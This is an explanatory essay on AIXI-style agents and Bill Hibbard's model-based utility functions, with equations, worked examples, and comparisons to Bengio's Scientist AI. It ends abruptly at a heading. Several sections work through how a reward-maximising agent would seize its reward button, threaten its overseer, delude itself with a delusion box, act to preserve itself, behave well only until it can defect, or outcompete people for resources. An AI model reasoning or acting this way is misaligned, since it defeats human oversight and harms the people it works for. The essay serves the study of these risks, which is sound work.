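# AIXI-style agents whose utility function asks humans to value predicted outcomes

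## What is an AIXI-style agent, and what does its utility function do?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of a general-purpose agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2000. The agent starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings. It predicts them by weighing every computer program that could be generating what it observes, and it takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can run AIXI, because it requires a computation that never ends. Its use is theoretical. Researchers can work out from its equations how a very capable goal-directed system would behave, including how it would misbehave, before anyone builds one.

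An AIXI-style agent keeps this structure but changes part of it. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison replaced the reward, which defines the agent's goal, with a utility function whose values are the ratings that learned models of people give to predicted futures. How far this gives an agent human values depends on what a utility function does in the equations.

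### Histories, predictions and utilities

At each discrete time step t, the agent sends an action a_t to its environment and gets back an observation o_t. Actions come from a finite set A and observations from a finite set O. The history h = (a_1, o_1, ..., a_t, o_t) records this exchange, and |h| is its length. Adding an action a to h gives ha, and adding the observation o that follows gives hao. The agent has no other access to the world, so Hibbard treats an outcome as a history.

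Three more ingredients complete the agent. The environment model ρ gives each history a probability, and from it follows the chance that observation o comes after action a:

ρ(o | ha) = ρ(hao) / Σ_o' ρ(hao')

where the sum runs over every observation o' that could have come instead. The utility function u gives each history a number between 0 and 1. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less: utility n steps ahead counts γ^n times as much as utility now. Since no utility exceeds 1, the discounted total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), even if the agent runs forever.

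The agent then chooses its actions by three equations:

v(h) = u(h) + γ max_a v(ha)

v(ha) = Σ_o ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

π(h) = argmax_a v(ha)

The first equation gives the value of a history as its utility plus the discounted value of the best next action. The second gives the value of an action as the average value over the possible next observations, weighted by their probability. Alternating between these two equations produces a tree of possible futures, much as a chess program alternates between its own moves and its opponent's replies. The third equation picks the highest-valued action at the top of the tree. The agent's policy, π, is the rule that assigns an action to every history.

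A small example shows what the predictions and the utility function each contribute. Suppose the agent has two steps left, and at each step it goes left or right and then observes 0 or 1. Going left brings observation 1 with probability 0.8, and going right brings it with probability 0.3, whatever happened before. Let the discount factor γ be 0.5, and let the utility u be 1 when the latest observation is 1 and 0 otherwise. The calculation starts with the last step, where left is worth 0.8 and right 0.3, so the agent will go left. Discounted to the current step, that choice is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Going left now is therefore worth 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 and going right 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, so the agent goes left.

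Now leave the environment, the probabilities and the discount alone and change only u.

| Utility is 1 when... | Value of left | Value of right | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| the latest observation is 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | left |
| the latest observation is 0 | 0.55 | 1.05 | right |
| both steps are over and the two observations differ | 0.36 | 0.385 | right |

The last row describes a preference that no single observation satisfies. The agent goes right first, then takes whichever action is more likely to produce the observation it has not yet had. A utility function on histories can express this kind of preference because it takes the whole history as input.

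### What makes AIXI special

AIXI uses one particular ρ and one particular u in these equations. Hutter defines ρ using a fixed universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. A program q counts as a possible explanation of the history h if, given the agent's actions as input, it outputs exactly the observations the agent received. Each program gets the weight 2^(−|q|), where |q| is its length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times the weight. ρ(h) is the sum of the weights of all programs that reproduce h. The agent learns because a program that gets one observation wrong is permanently excluded from the sum.

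AIXI uses reward as its utility function u. Each observation has two parts, an ordinary observation and a reward r between 0 and 1, and u(h) is the latest r. The utility function therefore returns a number supplied from outside the agent and does no evaluation itself.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that it maximises expected cumulative reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighing more. In a particular environment, an agent that starts out knowing something about its surroundings can get more reward than AIXI. Hibbard remarks that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car that AIXI drives.

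Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This is a weak guarantee, because Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments. For any two different policies, some computable environment replays the history up to the point where they first choose different actions, then gives one policy a reward of 1 forever and the other 0 forever. The other policy therefore cannot do at least as well in every environment.

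They also showed that AIXI's behavior depends heavily on the choice of universal machine, which the definition leaves open. For any computable policy, however foolish, some choice of machine gives a high prior probability to an environment where departing from that policy brings zero reward forever. An AIXI with this prior follows the policy as long as it expects more than a trivial return from it, so it never learns that departing would not have this result. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent, and notes that extra exploration reduces the problem. But the problem lies in ρ, so a better utility function alone would not fix it.

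AIXI is also incomputable. Some programs run forever without producing an answer, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which ones. A machine that tried to compute ρ(h) would always have programs still running, any of which might later print the right observations.

### Hibbard's finite substitute

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) replaced the weighted mixture of programs with the single most probable program. Hibbard's book makes this replacement computable by assuming that the universe is finite. The physicist Seth Lloyd had calculated that the observable universe can hold at most 10^120 bits, so Hibbard argues that an agent doesn't need models with unlimited memory. He restricts the models to finite stochastic loop programs, which have a fixed memory, use no recursion, set the number of rounds of each loop before the loop begins, and can draw random numbers.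 These programs always finish their step, so the halting problem doesn't arise.

A program with randomness in it does not simply match or fail to match a history. It gives the history a probability, P(h | q). If q produces observation 1 with probability 0.8 and observation 0 with probability 0.2, regardless of the action, then a history with observations 1, 0, 1 has probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. With φ(q) = 2^(−|q|) as the prior weight, the environment model is

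λ(h) = argmax_q P(h | q) φ(q)

and the agent predicts any longer history h' that extends h by ρ(h') = P(h' | λ(h)). For the history on which the agent learned its model, written h_m, the model is q_m = λ(h_m).

There are still infinitely many programs to choose from, but only finitely many can have the highest score. One crude program stores the observed sequence h in a table and prints it back. It reproduces h with certainty, so if it is n bits long, its score is exactly 2^(−n). Any longer program has a prior weight below 2^(−n), and since no probability exceeds 1, its score is also below 2^(−n). The highest-scoring program must therefore have n bits or fewer, and a machine can try all the programs of that length.

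The lookup table would predict nothing useful, but it rarely scores highest. Suppose the agent has seen 1,000 observations, 800 of them 1s. A table that stores them one by one takes at least 1,000 bits. The 0.8/0.2 program gives that sequence a probability of about 2^(−722), so it scores higher than the table if its code is shorter than about 278 bits.

The search is computable, but it takes time exponential in the length of the history, and Hibbard offers it as a theoretical framework rather than a method. Keeping only one program also discards every other explanation, including those that scored nearly as well. The selected program may not be the true one, because a random process can produce a misleading history.

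### Do the equations work with any utility function?

Neither version of ρ requires u to be a reward, and other proposals have used different kinds of utility. Alex Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) defines utility as a function of the program that generates the environment and the agent's actions, so that the agent optimizes what happens rather than what it observes. Without a continuity condition, this construction may have no best policy.

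In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) treat the general case, where the utility function assigns a number to entire histories, including infinite ones. They prove that an optimal policy exists if this function is continuous, which means roughly that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to any desired accuracy. Without continuity, an optimal policy may not exist. In their example, an agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first acts at step t, with no discounting. It should act at some point, but waiting one more step always gives a higher reward, so no policy is best. Hibbard's agents avoid this problem because discounting limits the contribution of everything from n steps ahead onwards to at most γ^n/(1 − γ).

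A harder problem is that some hypotheses predict only part of a history. Some programs in AIXI's mixture print a few observations and then compute forever without printing another, and no algorithm can filter them all out. As a result, the probabilities of all the continuations of a history add up to less than the probability of the history itself, and the agent needs some way to interpret the missing probability.

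The missing probability can be read as the chance that the interaction ends, in effect the agent's death. The utility function u must then assign a number to histories that end early. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to a real chance of death. They propose treating it as ignorance instead. The agent considers every way of spreading the missing probability over possible continuations and values a policy by the worst of them. This value is calculated with the Choquet integral, a form of expected value for non-additive probabilities. When rewards are never negative and can be 0, it equals the standard value function, because the worst continuation gives zero reward, just as death does.

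In other cases the reading can change the decision. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment where action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but action 2 also ends the interaction half the time. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2^(−t). Always taking action 1 is worth 1. Always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 if the missing probability means death. If it means ignorance and every reward must be 1 or 2, their definition gives 4/3. Hibbard's formula for ρ(o | ha), which rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, gives 2. So always taking action 2 is worse than always taking action 1 only if the missing probability means death.

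The technical advantage of the ignorance reading is that if a computation can approximate both the utility function and the agent's beliefs from below, it can also approximate the expected utility from below, though it never establishes how close the approximation is. Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and concede that ignorance does not in itself justify assuming the worst. None of this difficulty arises for Hibbard's finite programs, because each one always produces a next observation, so its probabilities add up to 1.

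The theorem about optimal policies concerns whether such agents are well defined. Both the theorem and the three equations take u as given, so they apply equally to a utility function that rates human misery at 1 and one that rates it at 0. Hibbard points out that a utility function can express any preferences over histories, provided the preferences are complete (they rank every pair, ties allowed) and transitive (if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C). Those preferences could be for a company's profits or for the welfare of mankind.

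Making the agent more intelligent does not determine u either. An agent that learns about human society will learn about law and morality too, but that knowledge goes into ρ and improves its predictions of what people will do. It affects what the agent pursues only if u refers to it. Somebody has to supply u, and the simplest way, which AIXI already includes, is for a person to watch the agent and send it a number. Hibbard rejects this method because the agent can gain control of the number. He instead takes the valuations from the people in the agent's environment model.

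## Why not simply have people reward the agent?

Rewarding the agent by hand is appealing because a person never has to write down what she values. She only has to recognize good work when she sees it. She watches what the agent does and presses a button whenever she approves. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each press and 0 for a step without one.

But because the agent's utility is just the latest reward, a press of the button counts the same whether the person was pleased, deceived or frightened, or whether the agent pressed it itself. Suppose honest work pleases the person 90% of the time and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Honest work is then worth 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90. The agent could instead spend five steps without reward taking the button from her, then press it at every step. If this plan is certain to work, it is worth 0.99^5/(1 − 0.99), or about 95.1. If it works with probability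 p, and a failed attempt ends all reward, it is worth 95.1p. The agent therefore takes the button when p is above about 0.946.

The same calculation applies to threatening the person, since a frightened person who presses the button at every step gives the agent the same rewards as stealing it would. High standards strengthen the incentive. If she approves only half the time, honest work is worth 50, and an attempt with a 53% chance of success is already the better plan.

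The chance of success, p, depends on how capable the agent is compared with the people guarding the button. While p is low, the agent works honestly for the same reason that later leads it to take the button. The person therefore can't infer from years of good behavior that the agent shares her aims.

Daniel Dewey made the general case against reward in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He argued that reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn to maximize reward, can in the real world only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, which is not the same as any human goal. Such an agent will change its surroundings in whatever way brings reward, whether or not this accomplishes what its designers intended. According to the online reference entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so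 its users could not train it to do what they wanted.

Hibbard's own early proposal had a similar weakness. In 2001 he suggested training AI on the signs of human happiness, which people show all the time without pressing anything. Yudkowsky objected that a machine could produce the signs without the happiness. Hibbard later granted that such a design may lead AI to alter people. In his book he mentions an agent that seeks human approval. It has no button to seize, but it gives people drugs that make them approve.

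### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) reduces the problem to the agent's control over its own observations. It adds a delusion box to the environment, which can rewrite an observation before it reaches the agent. Each action has two parts, a = (a_e, d), where a_e acts on the world outside the box and d is a program for the box to run. The world returns the observation o_e, and the agent receives o = d(o_e). At the start, d leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can replace it with a program that always sets the reward to 1.

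The agent does not know in advance that the box exists. Let P(DB) be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box. Counting the highest possible reward as 1,

value of using the box > P(DB) · 1

value of not using it < P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) · 1

Both bounds favor not using the box. If there is no box, the first line assigns zero reward to an agent that tries to use one, and the second assigns perfect reward to an agent that does not. Even so, the agent uses the box once P(DB) is above 1/(2 − r̄), which is about 0.91 for r̄ = 0.9 and 0.67 for r̄ = 0.5. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to raise P(DB) as high as necessary. They present their results as statements with supporting arguments rather than theorems with full proofs.

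Researchers call this behavior wireheading, after experiments in which James Olds and Peter Milner put wires into rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that sent current through the wires. Hibbard recounts that in later experiments, rats stimulated their reward centers instead of eating, to the point of starvation. The reward agent, however, only has to overwrite the reward. It still receives the rest of each observation and can reason as well as before, so it may be more active and dangerous than the comparison with rats suggests.

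How the agent would use that ability depends on what could still lower its reward. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment change the agent's code. In a simplified case, the agent either keeps its original code or becomes a "simpleton" that always sets the box to show 0. With its original code, the agent sets the box to show 1, so its reward is 1 exactly as long as that code is intact. Its best policy is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. Ring and Orseau expect this to hold more generally under reasonable conditions.

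Removing the reward does not by itself remove the agent's incentive to use the box. Ring and Orseau also considered an agent whose utility is 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal. It can program the box to show the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. An agent that seeks to predict its observations correctly can make the box produce a predictable sequence. Both agents must replace their real observations to do this, so they no longer see the world.

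The exception was a knowledge-seeking agent, whose utility is −ρ(h). It looks for histories it considered improbable, which rule out the most explanations of its environment. Reading back the output of its own program rules out very little, so this agent does not consistently use the box. Hibbard did not think this solved the problem, because the utility function suits only one purpose and could still lead the agent to harm people in pursuit of it, for example by taking their resources.

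### Can the agent work out what the reward stands for?

A more sophisticated agent might treat the reward as evidence about what people want, and pursue that instead of the reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that this fails too. Suppose people send a large reward because something about the world satisfies them, and leave the agent to work out what. The agent may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward.

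Both explanations fit every reward that people send honestly. They make different predictions only if the reward arrives when people are not satisfied, for instance because the agent has tampered with it. But then the agent observes a high reward, which cannot be evidence against the explanation that the reward itself was the goal. Cohen and colleagues call this a fundamental ambiguity in the data about the agent's goal. It gives the agent an incentive to intervene in how its reward is provided.

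The argument concerns an advanced agent that learns its goal from observations and plans in an environment it does not fully know. The argument also requires, among other assumptions, that the agent will form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person would. According to the University of Oxford's summary, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for activities like growing food. The reason resembles Ring and Orseau's result about survival. An agent that already receives the maximum reward can raise its expected total only by making that reward more secure, and more resources can nearly always do this, at least slightly.

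AIXI's utility function is reward by definition, so the argument doesn't depend on how the agent came to pursue reward. Training a system with rewards, however, could give it aims that earned reward in the past without making reward itself an aim. Such a system might refuse to tamper with the reward because doing so would change what it cares about. The argument still applies to any system that uses the rewards it receives to correct its idea of success and then pursues success.

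Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways around the problem and their concerns about each. One is myopia, where the agent plans only a short way ahead. In the button example, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.5 reduces the value of honest work to 1.8 and the value of taking the button to about 0.06, so the agent leaves the button alone. But it now counts anything ten steps ahead at less than a thousandth of its value, which makes it nearly useless for long projects. And if it found a way to take the button without losing a step of reward, it would prefer that to honest work, because taking the button would then be worth 2. The other proposals are imitating people, avoiding risk, inferring goals from human behavior, and quantilization, in which the agent picks at random from the better actions instead of always taking the best.

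### Utility from the state of the world

Hibbard's solution was to stop having the agent maximize its observations. He started from how he thinks about his dogs. When they are out of sight, he believes they are resting in the kitchen and is satisfied that they are reasonably happy. His observations helped him form this belief, but he values the dogs' condition rather than the observations.

A model-based utility function works the same way, in two steps. The agent first uses its environment model to infer what state the world is in, and then it assigns a value to that state. In the notation of Hibbard's book,

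u(h') = Σ_z' P(z' | h', q_m) u_q(h', z')

The sum covers every sequence z' of internal states that the model q_m could have gone through while producing the future history h'. P(z' | h', q_m) is the probability of each sequence given everything the agent has done and observed, and u_q(h', z') is the value of that sequence. If the model gives a patient a 90% chance of being healthy, and u_q is 1 for a healthy patient and 0 for a sick one, the utility is 0.9.

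If the agent forges the patient's test result to read "healthy", the model takes the forgery into account, because the history h' includes the agent's actions as well as its observations. A forged result would read "healthy" whatever the patient's condition, so it is no evidence of health. The probability and the utility both stay at 0.9. Hibbard explains in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) that a utility function that depends only on observations cannot take account of the agent's interference with them. This is why his result does not contradict Ring and Orseau's.

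Hibbard worked through two examples in his paper on model-based utility functions. The simpler one has a hidden value s, either true or false. The value s stays the same for four steps, and then the environment draws a new one at random. The agent normally observes s, but it can switch on a delusion box and observe whatever it chooses instead. At each step it guesses what s will be at the next step. Its utility is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if wrong.

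During an initial training period, a separate utility function makes the agent explore. If the agent switches the box on for a step or two to change what it sees, and then switches it off, the old value reappears. Something other than the observation must have stored that value, so the agent's model comes to include s as a separate variable.

With the box off, the agent can predict s with certainty at three steps out of four and has to guess at the fourth, so its average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it leaves the box on, it soon loses track of s. The model then gives true and false a probability of 0.5 each, so the utility is 0.5 whatever the agent guesses. The agent therefore leaves the box off.

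If the utility function compares the guess with the observation instead of with s, the agent can make the box show whatever it guessed, so its guess always matches.

| Utility is 1 when the guess matches... | Box off | Box on |
|---|---|---|
| the observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| the value of s in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The figure of 0.875 requires the agent to see the current value before guessing the next one. In the agent equations, however, each action comes before the observation of the same step, so two of every four guesses would be blind and the average would be 0.75. The agent would still be better off without the box when its utility depends on s.

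Hibbard concludes from the examples that the agent has a reason to keep observing, because it needs accurate estimates of the world's state to get high utility. This holds only when the agent can use what it learns. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of being healthy and the agent can do nothing to help. Before a genuine test, the utility is 0.9. The test will raise it to 1 with probability 0.9 and lower it to 0 with probability 0.1, so the expected utility is still 0.9. The test becomes worth running if the agent can treat a sick patient.

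Even in Hibbard's example, the agent can get the full 0.875 by looking only once every four steps, just after the environment draws the new value. So the utility function removes the benefit of forging observations, but it gives the agent a reason to look only when looking improves its choices.

In a deterministic environment, that reason can disappear. Hibbard points out that once the agent has an accurate model of such an environment, it can predict every later state without observing, so further observations add nothing to its utility. He answers that the physical universe is stochastic and that no agent can predict it perfectly. He also acknowledges that he has shown only by examples that model-based agents avoid self-delusion, and has not proved it for any broad class of agents.

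An agent might also try to get high utility by replacing its utility function u with one that is easier to satisfy. Hibbard argues that it would not, because it would judge the replacement by its current utility function. He assumes that the discount is constant, that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compares this to his reasons for not taking methamphetamine. He cares about his health and his wife now, and he can foresee that he would stop caring about them as an addict. This argument applies to any utility function, but it does not make reward safe, because an agent can take the reward button without changing its utility function.

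### What the designer must specify in advance

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent learns its model. If she knows the environment completely, as in chess, she can also supply the model and refer directly to its variables. If she knows nothing about the environment, she cannot write a model-based utility function. Her knowledge of the physical world falls between these extremes. She can use text, images or recordings to describe things she expects the model to contain, and the agent must then find the parts of its model that match.

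Hibbard gives the example of a utility function that is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. To use it, the agent has to identify John Smith and his health among the variables of a program that no human wrote. The description might match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching, or it might match several things. For example, a model of a hospital would contain both the patient's actual condition and the database record of it, and an agent that matched "health" to the record could raise its utility by editing the database. Hibbard assumes that matching algorithms exist and does not discuss how they work.

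Doctors can describe health and test for it, but nobody has a comparable description of a good future for humanity. Hibbard's later design does not require one. Its specification only has to identify the people in the learned model, so that the utility function can use the values they assign to predicted outcomes.

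## How does the utility function put a question to a human?

Hibbard expects that asking people to write down their values for an agent to act on would fail, because people don't know their own values well enough. He cites experiments in which men were shown photographs of two women's faces and chose the one they preferred. The experimenters then handed each man a photograph, and sometimes secretly gave him the one he had rejected. Many of the men happily explained why they had chosen it. People's judgments also shift with their recent experience, and their quick reactions can conflict with what they conclude after thinking.

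Hibbard models his alternative on machine translation. Programs that followed rules written by expert linguists were not very accurate, because language has too many special cases, and were outperformed by programs that learned statistically from large samples of real language. He expects that a system could similarly learn human values from what people say and do, even though nobody can state the rules.

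But learning human values accurately takes a very capable system, and such a system is dangerous if it acts without those values. Hibbard calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. He proposes dividing the work between two agents. The observing agent, π_model, learns about people and never acts. The acting agent, π_act, starts later and gets its utility function from what π_model has learned.

### Learning without acting

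The observing agent uses only the agent equation that finds the best-scoring program λ(h_m) for the history h_m. It has no equations for valuing futures or choosing actions. After a period that its designers set, it outputs the environment model q_m = λ(h_m).

This model has to predict the results of an agent's actions, including its questions to people. If h_m contained no questions, it would not show how people answer them. The history therefore needs to include actions, but π_model can't take any.

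Hibbard uses many separate surrogate agents. Each surrogate π_d communicates with one person d, in ordinary language and visually, and never with the other surrogates. The observing agent watches these conversations and how people interact with one another and their physical surroundings. It records the surrogates' actions in h_m in place of its own.

Limiting each surrogate to one person is supposed to stop it from learning how society works. Hibbard illustrates the danger with an imaginary company called Omniscience, which gives everyone an electronic companion connected to a central server. The server learns who influences whom and how ideas spread, so it can work out how to promote products and policies that benefit the company. A surrogate that knows only one person can't build such a model of society, and the observing agent, which does build one, can't act on it.

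A longer history and more computing power make q_m more accurate, which makes the acting agent's utility function more accurate. Hibbard suggests that the designers estimate the remaining error and start the acting agent only when the error falls below a limit they set in advance.

### Asking a model human

The environment model takes actions and returns observations, just as the real environment does. The acting agent can therefore talk to a model human the same way a surrogate talked to the real person. It enters a question as an action and reads the reply from the observations the model returns.

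Suppose the agent is considering a future history h', and z' is one sequence of internal states the model could go through in that future. Let h_d(z') be what person d experiences in z', and let u_d(z') be her values at the end of it, written as a utility function. The agent asks the modeled person d to rate her recent experience from 0 to 1.

The model contains randomness, so the same question can lead to different continuations. Let Z'' be the set of continuations z'' in which she gives a rating within a reasonable time limit. P(z'' | z') is the probability of each continuation and w(z'') is the rating she gives in it. Hibbard's equation 7.7 is

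u_d(z')(h_d(z')) = Σ_z'' P(z'' | z') w(z'') / Σ_z'' P(z'' | z')

where both sums run over Z''. The numerator adds up the ratings, weighted by their probabilities. The denominator is the total probability that she answers in time. The result is her average rating in the cases where she gives one.

For example, suppose the agent predicts that a woman called Ann will move to another city, and it asks its model of Ann to rate the experience.

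| Model Ann's rating | Probability | Rating × probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.240 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| no answer in time | 0.50 | not counted |

The products add up to 0.32 and the probability of an answer is 0.50, so the valuation is 0.32/0.50 = 0.64.

If the agent counted silence as a rating of 0, the valuation would be only 0.32. The difference matters when the experience causes the silence. If model Ann often fails to answer because the move has made her ill, equation 7.7 drops the cases that count most against moving. If she never answers, both sums are zero and the valuation is undefined. In a later version, Hibbard sets the valuation to 0 if the model predicts that the person will be dead when the agent asks, but this doesn't cover someone who is alive but silent.

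Equation 7.7 deals with one state sequence z'. The agent repeats the calculation for the other sequences that could have produced h' and weights each result by the probability of its sequence, as it did with the patient who had a 90% chance of being healthy.

Some people, such as young children, are not competent to judge their experiences. For them, Hibbard has the agent ask the model of a parent or guardian. A single parent of three would then supply four valuations, one for herself and one for each child.

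None of this requires anyone to understand how the model works inside. Hibbard stresses that people do not know how to explain human behavior by examining a learned model. The agent steps through the model's internal states to get their probabilities and check that they fit the history, but it never has to know what a state means. It only has to ask a question and read the answer, so Equation 7.7 avoids the matching problem in the John Smith example.

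The drawback is that the agent learns only what the person would say. If Ann would tell a questioner that she is happy when she isn't, an accurate model of her will produce the same false answer.

### Why ask a model instead of the person?

The agent has to compare far more futures than anyone could rate. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations, each step can go 100 ways, so five steps give 100^5 = 10^10 futures. At one minute per future, a person working without a break would need about 19,000 years to rate them all. A real person would also have to rate futures before they happened, whereas a model human can go through a predicted experience and then judge it.

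Hibbard compares the model to a long-married couple, who can often predict each other's tastes and finish each other's sentences. He expects that an AI with greater than human ability will learn people's values equally well if it observes them for long enough.

Using models of humans moves the work from people to computers. If the agent asks one million model humans about each of the 10^10 futures, a single decision takes 10^16 questions. The real number would be much higher, because each future can arise from many state sequences and each question can have many continuations. Hibbard acknowledges that nobody could compute his equations exactly with the resources of this universe.

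He suggests approximating the sums by Monte Carlo sampling, which means running the model a limited number of times at random and averaging the answers. All the answers lie between 0 and 1, so the standard error of an average over 10,000 independent runs is at most 0.005, however many continuations are possible. Sampling is less reliable for rare disasters. If a plan has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in disaster, 10,000 runs have only about a 1% chance of including a disaster. The agent must also repeat the sampling for every plan it compares.

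Hibbard also suggests dividing the model into modules. To ask Ann a question, the agent could run a small module that predicts conversations with her, rather than running the entire model of society.

The exponential search for the model also requires a lot of computation. Hibbard would shorten the search by adding built-in functions for known physical, biological and economic processes to the programming language. A program's length would include its calls to these functions but not their definitions, so programs that use established science would get higher prior weights and the search could concentrate on them.

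### What Proposition 7.1 proves

Hibbard supports the safety of the first stage with a short proof. Proposition 7.1 states that π_model will report λ(h_m) accurately and will not take any other unintended instrumental action. An instrumental action is one an agent takes because it helps with something else, such as seizing computers to calculate better.

The proof treats the score P(h_m | q) φ(q) as the observing agent's implicit utility function and the report as its implicit action. The score depends only on the program q and the history h_m. By the time the agent reports, h_m has already happened, so the report can't change it and a false report can't raise the score. The history may contain enough information to predict how people will use the model, but π_model does not make predictions, so it can't choose a report for its effects.

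Hibbard conceded in 2012 that the result may seem obvious, but he thought it worth proving because unintended behavior can be subtle. The proof shows that the observing agent, as defined, has no incentive to misreport.

A report is accurate if it matches λ(h_m), even if λ(h_m) does not match the world, so the proof does not establish that the model is right. The proof works equally well for a history of three observations, which is too short to reveal much about people. If the surrogates talk with people only in good times, the best-scoring program may be badly wrong about how those people would answer during a famine, and π_model will still report it.

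The proof also assumes that the agent finds the program with the highest score. A real system would have to stop its search early and accept a program that merely scores well. Many programs can fit the past about equally well and still predict different futures. The proof doesn't rule out the search stopping at a program with dangerous errors.

Hibbard wants the acting agent to update its model regularly, perhaps at every time step, so later histories will contain the effects of decisions based on earlier models. The agent scores each new model only on what has already happened, so it has no incentive to influence the next history. But a mistake in the model can persist. If the model wrongly predicts that people would hate a new kind of school, the agent never opens one, so the next history contains no evidence to correct the mistake.

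The proposition does not cover the surrogates, which Hibbard described in 2012 only as safe, human-level AI agents. This brings back part of the chicken-and-egg problem, because a human-level agent that talks with someone for years could manipulate her even if it knew nobody else. Keeping the surrogates ignorant of society would also be hard, because one that had learned to converse from the writing of millions of people would know a lot about society before its first conversation.

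The proposition also doesn't cover what people do with the report. Whoever receives q_m has a model of society like the one Omniscience built, and could use it for profit or power. Hibbard discusses a similar danger in his plan to test AI designs inside a simulation based on such a model. The testers would realize that a tested agent could serve their private purposes if they let it act in the real world. He wants their working culture to keep them aware of this temptation and the test results to be public.

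### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which has much in common with the observing agent. It consists of a world model, which generates explanations of the data, and an inference machine, which uses those explanations to answer questions. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and outputs the probability that the answer is correct.

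Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system poses the dangers of agency only if it combines intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world. Their design keeps the intelligence, aims to eliminate the goals, and limits the system's influence to the probabilities it gives. The observing agent matches their design in these respects.

λ(h_m) is a single program, whereas Scientist AI averages over all plausible explanations. Suppose only two programs are plausible and both fit the history equally well. One predicts that Ann would rate an outcome 0.9, and the other predicts 0.1. If the first is one bit shorter, it has twice the weight, so the average is (2/3) × 0.9 + (1/3) × 0.1, or about 0.63. Hibbard's agent would use 0.9 and ignore the one-in-three chance that Ann would rate the outcome 0.1. Bengio and colleagues warn that planning makes this kind of overconfidence worse, because an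 agent searching for the best plan can find "false treasures" that exist only in its model.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the proposal further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They would label the training data to separate facts from things people said. If Ann wrote that a bridge is safe, the data would record as a fact only that she wrote it. Whether the bridge is safe would be a hidden variable whose probability the predictor estimates. The labels are supposed to keep the predictor from imitating people. The paper specifies what the labeling must achieve but gives no algorithm for it.

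In Hibbard's design, a valuation is a prediction of what someone would say about an outcome. A Scientist AI could make such a prediction, but that would not mean it had judged whether the outcome is good. Bengio and colleagues note that even if moral claims are true or false, nothing guarantees that their predictor would converge on the moral truth.

Their safety argument is close to Proposition 7.1. They require consequence-invariant training, which means that training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards a predictor for what happens when people use its predictions. The predictor can forecast the effects of an action, but it gains nothing by bringing them about. Unlike Hibbard, they also consider predictors that fall short of the optimum. They prove, under stated assumptions, that

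probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The possible predictors are grouped by their error on the training objective, and R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply this fraction. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

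Bengio and colleagues don't measure either number. They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors in the predictor's estimates of risk, and that C_bad is small because training has no signal that directly favors such errors. How reassuring the bound is depends on these two arguments. It doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

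Predictions can also change what they predict. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested having the system describe a world in which it does not exist or has no influence. This prevents self-fulfilling predictions but makes the forecasts less accurate in the real world, where people read and respond to them. In the 2026 version, the predictor can treat the release of its own prediction as an event and forecast the effects. Hibbard's model has a related weakness. It learns from a period when only the surrogates act, but the acting agent uses it to predict a world that contains that agent.

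Hibbard's second stage deliberately builds an agent around a predictor, something Bengio and colleagues warn against. They point out that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal and then carrying out the answers.

Scientist AI is supposed to help researchers and check other AI agents' proposed actions. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to deploy a software patch, and Scientist AI predicts the consequences and compares them with safety limits before letting the agent proceed. This check only has to recognize unacceptable actions, whereas π_act searches for the action with the highest expected ratings. Hibbard's design therefore needs valuations accurate enough to rank all the futures its agent compares.

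### Could the model humans be harmed?

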